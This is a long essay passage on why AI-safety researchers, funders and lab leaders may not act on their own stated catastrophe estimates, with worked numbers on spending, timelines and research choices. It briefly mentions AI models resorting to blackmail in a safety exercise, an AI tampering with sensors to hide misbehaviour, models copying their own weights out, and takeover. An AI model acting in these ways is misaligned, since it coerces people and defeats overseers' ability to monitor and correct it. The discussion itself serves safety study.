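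Carlsmith found that his gut also reacted to AI developments he had already expected. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and organized a Valentine's Day party. At a gut level, he immediately took more seriously the idea that he might live in a simulation himself. Yet a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see something like this, and a friend had told him as much. When a person's gut is surprised by something she had predicted, it has probably failed to use what she already knew, rather than picked up on counterevidence she wasn't aware of.

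Sempere's unease and a soldier's calm therefore deserve different weights. A feeling is informative only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a researcher feels uneasy about 80 percent of bad arguments and 40 percent of good ones. If she initially thinks an argument is as likely to be good as bad, her unease should lower her confidence in it from 50 to 33 percent. Now suppose she would feel calm about AI 95 percent of the time if it were safe and 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous, because nothing has happened yet in either case. If she starts with a 20 percent estimate that AI is dangerous, noticing that she is calm should lower it only to about 19 percent.

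People whose gut feeling understates a risk from a distance might also overstate it up close. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she boards, but she shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith accepts this, but on AI he generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because he will have seen more by then. To be consistent, he says he would also defer to his future self if he saw a very advanced AI and found it less frightening than expected. But that later calm could mislead him, since people get used to new technology quickly. A system that once sounded terrifying may seem harmless because the rest of his life still feels ordinary when it arrives.

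### Estimates in 2025 and 2026

Axios describes the year before September 2026 as one of huge leaps in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and contribution to AI research. Yet some prominent estimates didn't move. Hinton's range, for example, dates back at least to the year he won the Nobel Prize, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*.

A coherent estimate would normally move over such a period. A comment on Carlsmith's essay cites a result by the economist Ned Augenblick that the squared changes in a coherent person's credence should add up, on average, to the expected fall in p(1 − p). For someone at 15 percent who will eventually learn the truth, p(1 − p) falls from 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 to zero. A change of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the sum, so if her estimate always moved one point at a time, she should expect about 1,275 changes. *You should update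 by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* treats p(doom) as such a random walk. One reader objected that history need not unfold like a random walk. A few large shocks could indeed replace most of the small changes. Hinton's range is also wide enough to hide many small changes.

Larger panels changed their estimates modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to estimate AI's impact by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their estimate by no more than one point. However, the question was about impact rather than danger, and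 the panel answered before the worst incidents of the summer.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) documents in unusual detail how its writer's estimate rose from 3.38 percent to 17.42 percent in just over a year. The writer first combined probabilities for 11 claims and got 37.5 percent, which "seemed far too high", and so applied discounts that cut it to 3.38 percent. A year later the same method gave 42.2 percent before discounts, which the old discounts would have cut to about 4 percent. Almost all of the rise came from dropping two of the discounts and reducing a third, which reflected superforecasters' much lower estimates. The writer now gives the superforecasters' median of 0.88 percent a weight of 60 percent, which yields 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42.

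The writer gave an argument for each discount behind the 3.38 percent, but started looking for discounts because the first answer felt wrong. The writer admits that the 60 percent weight is also a matter of judgment. Past accuracy is little help in choosing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

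AI progress was faster than many forecasters expected, so people who thought fast progress dangerous had good reason to raise their risk estimates. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. AI had reached 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic.

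Incidents are harder to interpret, because the same one can be good or bad news depending on what a person expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz found some of the disclosures in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report alarming. He still came away moderately more positive, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. The writer with the 17.42 percent estimate became more hopeful in one respect, because the summer's incidents suggested that dangerous behavior might appear gradually and give people time to respond. The writer still thought people would probably fail to stop a rogue superintelligence.

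Researchers sometimes design demonstrations to affect people's feelings. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that an exercise in which AI models resorted to blackmail was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the danger. Those people learned something new and should probably have raised their risk estimates. A safety researcher who had expected models to behave this way had much less reason to raise hers, however disturbing she found the transcript.

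Earlier forecasts make this easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. Suppose an expert holds both views and thinks the two scenarios equally likely. Her overall estimate should be 6 percent, and it should rise to 10 percent if progress proves rapid. If she then says 30 percent, she should be able to name something else she learned. If she can point only to the rapid progress, her 10 percent was probably too low when she gave it.

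## Effects on priorities, deadlines and research choices in safety teams

A safety team can have a sound estimate of the risk and still neglect it when setting a budget, planning a project or choosing a topic. People tend to compare a budget with last year's, a deadline with how long such work usually takes, and a topic with what their colleagues are publishing, and they rarely make these choices by multiplying probabilities. If the team's members put the risk at 10 percent but feel that life will go on as normal, that feeling could affect any of these comparisons. Nobody seems to have traced this step by step inside a team. Records exist of the field's funding, staffing, published plans and research topics, but the gap is only one possible cause of the patterns in them.

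### What a 1 percent risk is worth

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what avoiding the danger is worth, without counting future generations. US government agencies value an average American life at around $10 million when they judge safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death should therefore be worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. Because the $100,000 protects decades of life, Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years before the danger might arrive, which comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

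Scope insensitivity is no obstacle to this reasoning, because each person is paying only to protect her own life and doesn't have to grasp eight billion deaths. But the multiplication works only for small risks. At a 10 percent risk it gives $1 million, which most people could never pay. It also gives the value of removing the risk completely, which spending may not achieve.

Jones's model takes account of how well the spending works. A typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk, and the best division satisfies

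s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income she spends on reducing the risk, δ is the probability of catastrophe, and V is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones first tries values he considers cautious: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8 percent of her income.

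In his main calculation, he is more optimistic about what money can do. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's entire output would remove a quarter of it. With ten years to prepare, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of output every year. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output through reduced economic activity during the Covid pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

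The best amount to spend is sometimes nothing. In the main calculation, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety, but if spending were five times less effective, it would buy only 60 cents' worth and wouldn't be worthwhile. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the risk at random between 0 and 2 percent and varied the other assumptions. The average best share was 8.1 percent of output, and spending at least 1 percent was justified in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent, the best amount was zero, mainly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, though about one run in eight still gave zero. So a person who puts the risk at several percent, and is as frightened as that warrants, still has no reason to spend anything if she thinks money can't help.

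A team leader could apply similar reasoning to a $20 million monitoring system that would cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. In expectation, it would save 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives, at $25 each. But the reduction feels negligible, and $20 million is a large request to make of a finance department. If she drops the request for that reason, the gap between stated risk and felt urgency has changed her team's priorities. She may also drop it because she reasonably doubts whether the system would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points or not at all. Her colleagues couldn't tell from the decision alone which reason she had.

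### Current spending and staff

Philanthropists are spending far less than society as a whole should spend according to Jones's model. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in the summer of 2026, lists figures for the main funders that add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the figures are guesses from public information. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, the 2026 estimate is twice what it moved in the first half of the year. The total also includes some money twice, because some of the funders give to one another.

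One percent of US output would be about $290 billion a year, some 160 times the 2026 total. The bulletin leaves out government spending and the labs' spending on their own safety work, including any computing power they have promised to it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data set of 323 events published in July 2026, found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, with $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute alone. Even if labs and governments together spent ten times as much as the philanthropists, the total would be about $20 billion, or 7 percent of the $290 billion.

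The field also has few people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. The writer looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess of its headcount. Readers thought the guesses of 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low. One reader, who noticed that past estimates had always needed raising, suggested the true technical total might be 1.5 or 2 times as large.

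In March 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people making AI more capable. According to the 2025 analysis, the number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21 percent a year. One reader of the analysis cited figures suggesting that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of the field even as their number rises.

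These shortfalls could have causes other than numbness. Most of the people who could pay for more safety work have never endorsed a probability of AI catastrophe, so they have no estimate to compare their feelings with. Jones's typical person also decides for everybody, whereas a real country that spent 1 percent of its output would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every other country. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if its ministers are frightened.

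Money can also be hard to use. In *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), Chuzeville asks how much new philanthropic money could reach AI safety over the next decade, and how much the field could use well. The analysis starts from an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets, only part of which would go to AI safety. A field with 1,100 full-time staff can't hire 10,000 experienced researchers next year. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that if AI soon automates AI research, people will be scarcer than money, because tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to spend usefully in so little time.

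The jump in philanthropy between 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that donors became more afraid. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total. Forethought also expects people in AI safety to become fairly rich from their investments in AI companies, which would let them give more even if their feelings didn't change.

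Better evidence would come from a funder or team leader who has endorsed a risk estimate, controls a budget and believes more money would help. If she spends as though the risk were a tenth of her estimate and can't explain why, a gap between her estimate and her felt urgency becomes a good explanation for her spending.

### One year or four

A researcher who expects AI to change the world soon has to consider whether her work will be finished in time to matter. Suppose she is choosing between a one-year project worth 50 units and a four-year project worth 100, and either is worthless if dangerously capable AI arrives before it is finished. The table shows the chance of finishing each project in time according to her considered timeline, and according to a gut feeling that things will carry on as normal.

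| | One-year project | Four-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Value if finished in time | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of finishing in time, on her considered timeline | 85% | 40% |
| Expected value | 42.5 | 40 |
| Chance of finishing in time, as it feels to her | 98% | 90% |
| Expected value | 49 | 90 |

By her own estimates the one-year project is slightly better, but the four-year project feels almost twice as good. Choosing the longer project loses her only 2.5 units here. The loss could be much larger, because her timeline no longer affects her plans. If her considered chance of finishing the longer project were 10 percent instead of 40, she would probably still feel 90 percent sure of finishing it, and the same choice would lose her 32.5 of the 42.5 units she could have had.

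The comparison leaves out some practical considerations. After the first year she could start another short project. If it is also worth 50 and has a 70 percent chance of finishing in time, it adds 35 units, and the two short projects together easily beat the long one. But a long project may produce something useful in its second year, and there may not be many one-year projects as good as the first.

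A likely case of a gap between stated risk and planning would be a researcher who says there is a 60 percent chance of dangerous AI within four years but writes a detailed schedule for her project's fourth year without mentioning that possibility. She may have an excuse, since universities and funders often ask for schedules of a set length, and a doctoral student can't shorten her degree just because she is worried. The numbers here are invented, and no survey shows whether safety researchers plan this way.

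### Missing plans for 2027

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wrote in *What's the short timeline plan?* that AI might be able to replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. Several AI companies had said they expected roughly the same, and he thought people with longer timelines should still give it a chance of more than 10 percent. Yet he knew of no detailed public plan for making such AI safe. He thought the lists others had published were insufficient for the stakes, though he added that their writers had probably not meant them as full plans.

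Hobbhahn wanted to have a good answer ready if a lab told him that it fully believed it would build such AI by 2027 and would carry out his plan, provided the delay was no longer than three months. He thought the lab would, at a minimum, have to keep anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and keep the model from copying them elsewhere. The first AI that greatly sped up safety research would also have to be honest, or at least unable to carry out a secret plan against its developers. He listed measures for achieving both, but compared the list to adding brakes to a car without considering seatbelts or airbags.

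One reader of *What's the short timeline plan?* objected that Hobbhahn had assumed that governments would not intervene and that the main tools available were technical. The reader thought a plan could also include work to make the US government more likely to intervene, or to act usefully if it did.

A company that expects such AI in 2027 but has published no plan for it does not necessarily lack urgency. Hobbhahn could see only what companies had made public, and a lab may keep its plan secret because publishing it would help thieves or let outsiders hold the lab to it. A lab may also have looked for a workable plan and not found one. Even Hobbhahn, whose concern is not in doubt, called his own suggestions a best guess with almost no theory behind it.

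Writers and labs have published more since then, but not quite the plan Hobbhahn asked for. *AI 2027*, a scenario whose lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, is a forecast rather than a plan. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 disclosed problems the company had found. A month later, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That is a harder problem than Hobbhahn's, since his plan only had to get safely to AI that could help with the rest. Still, secrecy can't fully explain the lack of a published plan if a team leader at the company says publicly that none exists. A lack of urgency doesn't explain it well either, at least in Hubinger's case, since he works on the problem full-time.

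### Planning for later dates

It would also be a mistake for everyone to plan only for 2027. A timeline is a spread of probabilities over many years, and people who reduce it to a single date often treat that date as a deadline. Suppose a researcher's median date for dangerously capable AI is 2031, meaning she thinks it is as likely to arrive after that date as before. She might abandon a project that would finish in 2032, although by her own estimates it has almost a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of such AI within five years should reduce the value of a five-year project by only a fifth, and a good project can often still be worth doing after that reduction. However, uncertainty doesn't justify assuming whichever date is convenient. A government minister who hears "somewhere between 2 and 25 years" and prepares only for 25 is ignoring most of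 that range.

Forethought compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines the "leverage" of a date as the good that a piece of work would do if that date turned out to be right, leaving aside how likely the date is. Forethought accepts two reasons people often give for thinking the early date has the most leverage. Fewer people are preparing for it, and a rushed transition makes an AI takeover more likely. But a later date gives the field more time to learn and grow, and a field that grows by 20 percent a year is more than four times as large after eight years. The world may also be better prepared by then for other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power.

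Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start work immediately would manage this, so they should focus on the earlier date. Donors have more leverage in the 2035 case, because organizations will have had time to grow and use donors' money. Forethought describes the note as rough, and the figures rest on judgments such as how much influence China would have by 2045.

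Someone who thinks AI will probably not arrive soon may still act urgently if she expects her work to matter more in the case where it does. *Timelines to what?* applies this reasoning to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree that would make her 40 percent more effective in each later year. It weights arrival dates before 2029 three times as heavily as dates from 2029 to 2036, and later dates a third as heavily as that middle period. The paper adapts these weights from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and warns that they may be totally wrong. If she puts 20 percent on the early period, 40 percent on the middle one and 40 percent on the late one, the early period gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.13), or about 53 percent, of the weight in her decision. She might reasonably skip the degree and start work now, and a friend who knew only that she gave the early dates 20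 percent might think she was panicking.

Urgency can also stay the same when timelines change. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety, conducted after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, but they were just as committed. Their reasons make sense on their own terms, so this isn't necessarily a sign that their feelings don't follow their estimates. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that many people should be working on human-level AI even if it were possible only within 30 years. If preparation takes a decade or more, moving the expected date from 2030 to 2032 is no reason to slow down.

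### Looking where the light is

Some researchers believe that most of the field is working on the wrong problems. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares asked whether each of a series of research proposals would solve a problem he calls the "sharp left turn", even if it achieved everything its supporters hoped for. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond what its developers trained it to do, and that the training that made it behave well won't extend with them.

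He thought few would. He compared the field to pandemic planners who spend most of their effort getting people to eat healthier food to strengthen their immune systems. He thought hardly anyone was working on the central problem, though he didn't consider it extraordinarily hard, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed". He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and was pleasantly surprised by how many other proposals touched on the problem. He also warned that he had written the other side of most of his dialogues himself and had probably misunderstood some of the people in them.

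The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* in late 2024 and tried to explain how the field had got there. He compared researchers to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there, and he described two ways they end up doing the same.

Selection is one influence on which safety research gets done. Suppose two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows, even when its developers can't check the answers. She learns a lot about why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on having AIs debate each other so that people can judge their claims. He soon has small results to show, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. After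 enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field are working on things that produce results quickly, whether or not those things matter.

The other is what Wentworth calls flinching away. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices a deep difficulty, which is that an AI could tamper with the sensors and hide its misbehavior from everyone who relies on them. She wonders for a moment whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, can't see how to begin, and turns back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, for instance that easier work will make useful progress. Often she doesn't need one, because her friends already treat her work as valuable.

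Selection doesn't depend on how anyone feels. Alice and Bob could both be terrified, and Bob would still have the better publication list. Carol's flinch is more relevant to the gap between stated risk and felt urgency, but she may be avoiding the discomfort of having no ideas, and even someone very afraid of AI can do that. A stronger sense of danger might keep her at the hard problem, because easy progress would no longer satisfy her. It might equally make her want the relief of getting something done. Wentworth's remedy doesn't involve fear. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they tend to see ways to approach the hard problems when others don't.

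Some evidence suggests that the field's subject matter has changed. *A genealogy of AI safety* sorts its events by type and finds that "foundations and strategy", which includes the mathematical theory of ideal agents and the broadest thinking about global risks, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical safety work, mostly on real models, rose to about 60 percent. But those foundational shares represent six of nine events in the early period and about five of 82 in the recent one. Five events in two and a half years is a faster rate than six in nine years, so foundational work seems to have continued while other work grew faster, although the data set covers recent years much more thoroughly. "Foundational" also doesn't mean the same thing as "hard", since Soares endorses interpretability, which counts here as technical safety.

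The data set also suggests that grants alone don't determine what researchers study. Interpretability has attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in listed grants would predict. But labs and startups pay for much of that research, so their funding may influence researchers' choices in the way Wentworth says grants do.

### The case for tractable work

Researchers are often right to work on problems they can solve. Suppose solving the hardest problem would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and one more researcher raises the chance of solving it by 1 in 10,000. Her expected contribution is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 points. If she instead worked on a monitoring tool that had an even chance of success and would cut the risk by 0.01 points, her expected contribution would be 0.005 points, five times as much. A reviewer who rated *The Field of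 AI Alignment* negatively similarly argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. The reviewer also thought Wentworth was partly complaining that other researchers didn't share his taste, and noted that most work in any field is poor.

The answer depends on how many people are already working on the hard problem. If it is badly neglected, one more researcher might raise the chance of a solution by 1 in 1,000, which makes her contribution worth 0.01 points, twice as much as the tool. Soares was criticizing how the field as a whole divides its effort, which doesn't imply that every researcher should switch. He wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing about a hundred fairly independent attempts at the central problem, he would start to think the odds might be favorable, even though he expected any one of them to fail.

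A bigger disagreement is whether work on today's models will help with much more capable ones. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the monitoring tool may stop working just when people need it, so its value could be close to zero. If AI improves gradually, each generation of safety tools may help researchers make the next generation safe, and the easy problems may lead to the hard ones. Researchers who work on real models also find out when they are wrong, while someone who spends five years on pure theory may not find out until the end. These are questions about AI, and how frightened researchers are doesn't answer them.

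Another reviewer found much of Wentworth's post insightful, including his description of flinching, but thought people could do great alignment research by following their curiosity and judgment, without trying to solve "the problem" directly. If so, a researcher may choose a topic because it interests her, feel no dread while working on it, and still produce something important.

The gap is a more likely explanation for a researcher's choice of topic when that topic conflicts with her own view of what matters. An interviewer could check for this conflict by asking her what would have to go right for humanity to survive and how her project would help. She might name a problem she is qualified to work on, say that hardly anyone is working on it, and then describe a paper on something else. The gap could explain that choice, but so could the need for a publication to get her next job or a new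 grant to keep her visa.

### When alarm favors haste

Too much felt urgency can distort the same choices in the other direction. If the four-year project in the earlier example were worth 150 units instead of 100, its expected value on the researcher's considered timeline would be 0.4 × 150 = 60, compared with 42.5 for the short project. But suppose she reads about a frightening incident and for some weeks feels she has a 70 percent chance of finishing the short project in time and a 15 percent chance of finishing the long one. The expected values now seem to be 35 and 22.5, so she chooses the short project and gives up 17.5 units. She would be right to switch if the incident really had changed her considered timeline that much.

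The mistake is worse when she has already started the long project. After two years, she has only two left, and on reflection she might put her chance of finishing at 65 percent. The project's expected value is then 0.65 × 150 = 97.5 units. If she abandons it and spends three months looking for something faster, she will probably find a project worth less, since otherwise she would have chosen that one first. A team whose members do this after every alarming headline will finish very little and may burn out.

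Some work can't wait until people feel calmer. Forethought mentions reaching out to students, supporting politicians who are still in junior offices, and helping a strong AI safety community develop in China. These take years to pay off, so if AI arrives in 2035, the best time to start may be now. Alarm can also push researchers toward easy problems, because those give quick results. A safety team working mostly on small, publishable projects might therefore feel either too little urgency or too much.

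There is little evidence that alarm has made the field as a whole give up slow projects. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organizations in 2024, more than in any other year, and building an organization is slow work. The clearest example of a group that did give up a long-term project is probably the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. Two years earlier, Soares had written that, at the pace of the previous decade, the kind of research the institute supported would take about a century to yield enough understanding to align AI. Anyone who believed that and expected dangerous AI within a decade or two would have good reason to stop that research, whether or not they were afraid.

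## Decisions by the leaders of AI labs

The leaders of a lab decide how much computing power its safety team gets, how long the team may test a model, and whether to start the next training run. Several of them have said that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they continue to build it. They may not feel the danger they describe, but a terrified leader might also keep building if he thought that stopping would only let someone more careless take the lead.

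### What the leaders have said

In an October 2023 interview quoted in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that the technology "is developed and everything goes fine!" In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

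Sam Altman has been vaguer. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The greatest threat can still be unlikely, so this implies no particular probability. He also said that year that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, which implies a probability above 50 percent if he meant it. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20 percent.

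| Leader | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015 | "Greatest threat", no number | End of humanity |
| Altman | 2015 | "Probably" | End of the world |
| Amodei | 2022 (staff memo) | 20 to 30 percent | Destruction or permanent stunting of humanity |
| Amodei | 2023 | 10 to 25 percent | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization |
| Amodei | 2025 | 25 percent | Things go "really, really badly" |
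| Musk | 2025 | Up to 20 percent | Extinction |

A risk estimate can change a great deal depending on which outcome it covers. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future by then. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another page of the supplement, reproduces both estimates. Amodei's figures cover broad outcomes like the second, so they don't show how likely he thinks it is that AI kills everyone.

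His gloss is also wrong as arithmetic. If there is a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the other 75 percent includes every outcome that is bad but not catastrophic. Amodei has often warned of serious economic disruption, so he presumably doesn't think every outcome in that 75 percent is fine.

### Bridges and anesthetics

Yudkowsky and Soares call the gloss "a radical case of scope neglect", another name for scope insensitivity. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is 10,000 to 25,000 times the 1 in 100,000 risk that bridge engineers treat as their limit. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if engineers forecast a 10 to 25 percent chance that a bridge would kill even one person, the government would close it to traffic at once.

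The comparison with a bridge shows how far the leaders' estimates fall outside normal engineering practice. It isn't good evidence of scope neglect, though, because a cheerful remark in an interview can't show how Amodei's concern varies with the number of deaths. He may have considered that number and decided that the benefits of AI, or the danger of leaving the field to others, outweighed the deaths. These considerations matter less for an unsafe bridge, because the town can keep using its ferry and nobody else will build a worse bridge in the same place.

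A footnote in the supplement makes a better comparison, with anesthesia. By the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. The rate stayed about the same for more than two decades, at over a hundred times its current level, until the profession adopted simple monitoring standards. Hyman and Silver, whom the footnote quotes, suggest that anesthetists had grown used to a rate that looked excellent by the standards of health care. Anesthesia was well worth having, but anesthetists accepted far more risk than they needed to. They lose patients one at a time, so their mistake didn't come from failing to grasp large numbers. Lab leaders could be making the same mistake even if they are right to build AI.

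In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that the US government test frontier models much as it tests aircraft, and block the release of any that aren't safe enough. His 25 percent estimate of disaster covers everything AI might do in the coming years, so he can consistently believe that this year's model would pass, even though no regulator would certify an airliner with that level of risk.

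### If stopping alone changes little

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes the labs as in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone benefits if everyone slows down but a company that pauses alone falls behind. Anthropic has made the same argument. In a comment on Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) relays the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

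Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the rough example of a careful lab that thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI first and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Dearnaley concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

Whether a careful lab improves the odds by competing depends partly on how it affects the other labs. Suppose three labs are equally likely to be first, and the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if the careful lab is first and 60 percent if either of the others is. The overall chance is then about 67 percent if the careful lab competes and 60 percent if it drops out. But the careful lab may also make the others hurry. If that lowers the chance of a good outcome by 7 percentage points whichever lab is first, the overall chance falls to just under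 60 percent, and dropping out becomes slightly better. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), partly because he thinks a company can set a good example from second place.

If the race is the real reason leaders keep going, a leader who fully felt the risk would still not stop alone, but he would press much harder for a slowdown that bound everyone and would welcome rules that applied equally to his rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that people who cited China as their reason for racing should at least have raised the idea of a treaty, and that OpenAI's founders had not given China as a reason at the start. That objection has had less force against Amodei since September 2026,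 when he called for coordination with China. According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores raised a more specific objection, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company trapped in a race might object to a particular bill, but the race would be a poor justification for opposing most bills of this kind.

### Benefits, money and optimism

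Amodei says he feels urgency, but he says so in a passage about AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and adds, "I feel the urgency personally." His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If vivid experience strengthens feeling, as research on flood insurance suggests, these experiences would make him feel the harm of delay more strongly than the danger of AI, because he has no comparable memory of an AI catastrophe.

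Large benefits are a good reason to build AI but a weaker reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. A delay that cut the chance of everyone dying by 1 percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. On these invented assumptions, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.4 percentage points or more. A leader who is building AI for its benefits and comes to feel the risk fully would therefore keep building, but would accept a delay whenever they thought it would reduce the risk enough.

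Money and status could explain the same conduct without any such calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who recognizes the danger but expects her company, or Google, to destroy the world whether or not she works there. If she stays, she at least gets a very large salary and a chance of being on the winning side. They think such explanations are somewhat overdone, though Musk has said something similar about himself. In June 2025 he said that AI was coming whatever he did, and that he could be either a spectator or a participant: "I'd rather be a participant".

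Fear for their own lives is a weak check on the leaders of AI labs. Suppose a chief executive could cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point by closing his company. At the $10 million that US agencies assign to a life, this is worth 0.005 × $10 million = $50,000 to him. A rich man would pay more than that for his own safety, but he would be unlikely to give up his whole company. The same reduction in risk would save 40 million lives in expectation. A leader who felt the full dread of his own death might therefore still keep to his schedule unless he also cared about other people.

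Some leaders may expect to succeed at reducing the risks. Amodei thinks the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make them "very small". He writes in Part 2 that he never accepted the picture of AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. On the supplement page that lists the experts' estimates, they object to giving a single p(doom) because it hides how much depends on society's response.

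This makes Amodei's 25 percent easier to understand. If good choices would bring the risk down to 1 percent and bad ones would leave it at 40 percent, an overall estimate of 25 percent means he sees about a 62 percent chance of bad choices (0.62 × 40 + 0.38 × 1 ≈ 25). Someone with those beliefs could reasonably run a lab if he thought that running it made good choices more likely. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post guesses that Amodei puts the risk very low, possibly under 1 percent, if his own company reaches superintelligence first.

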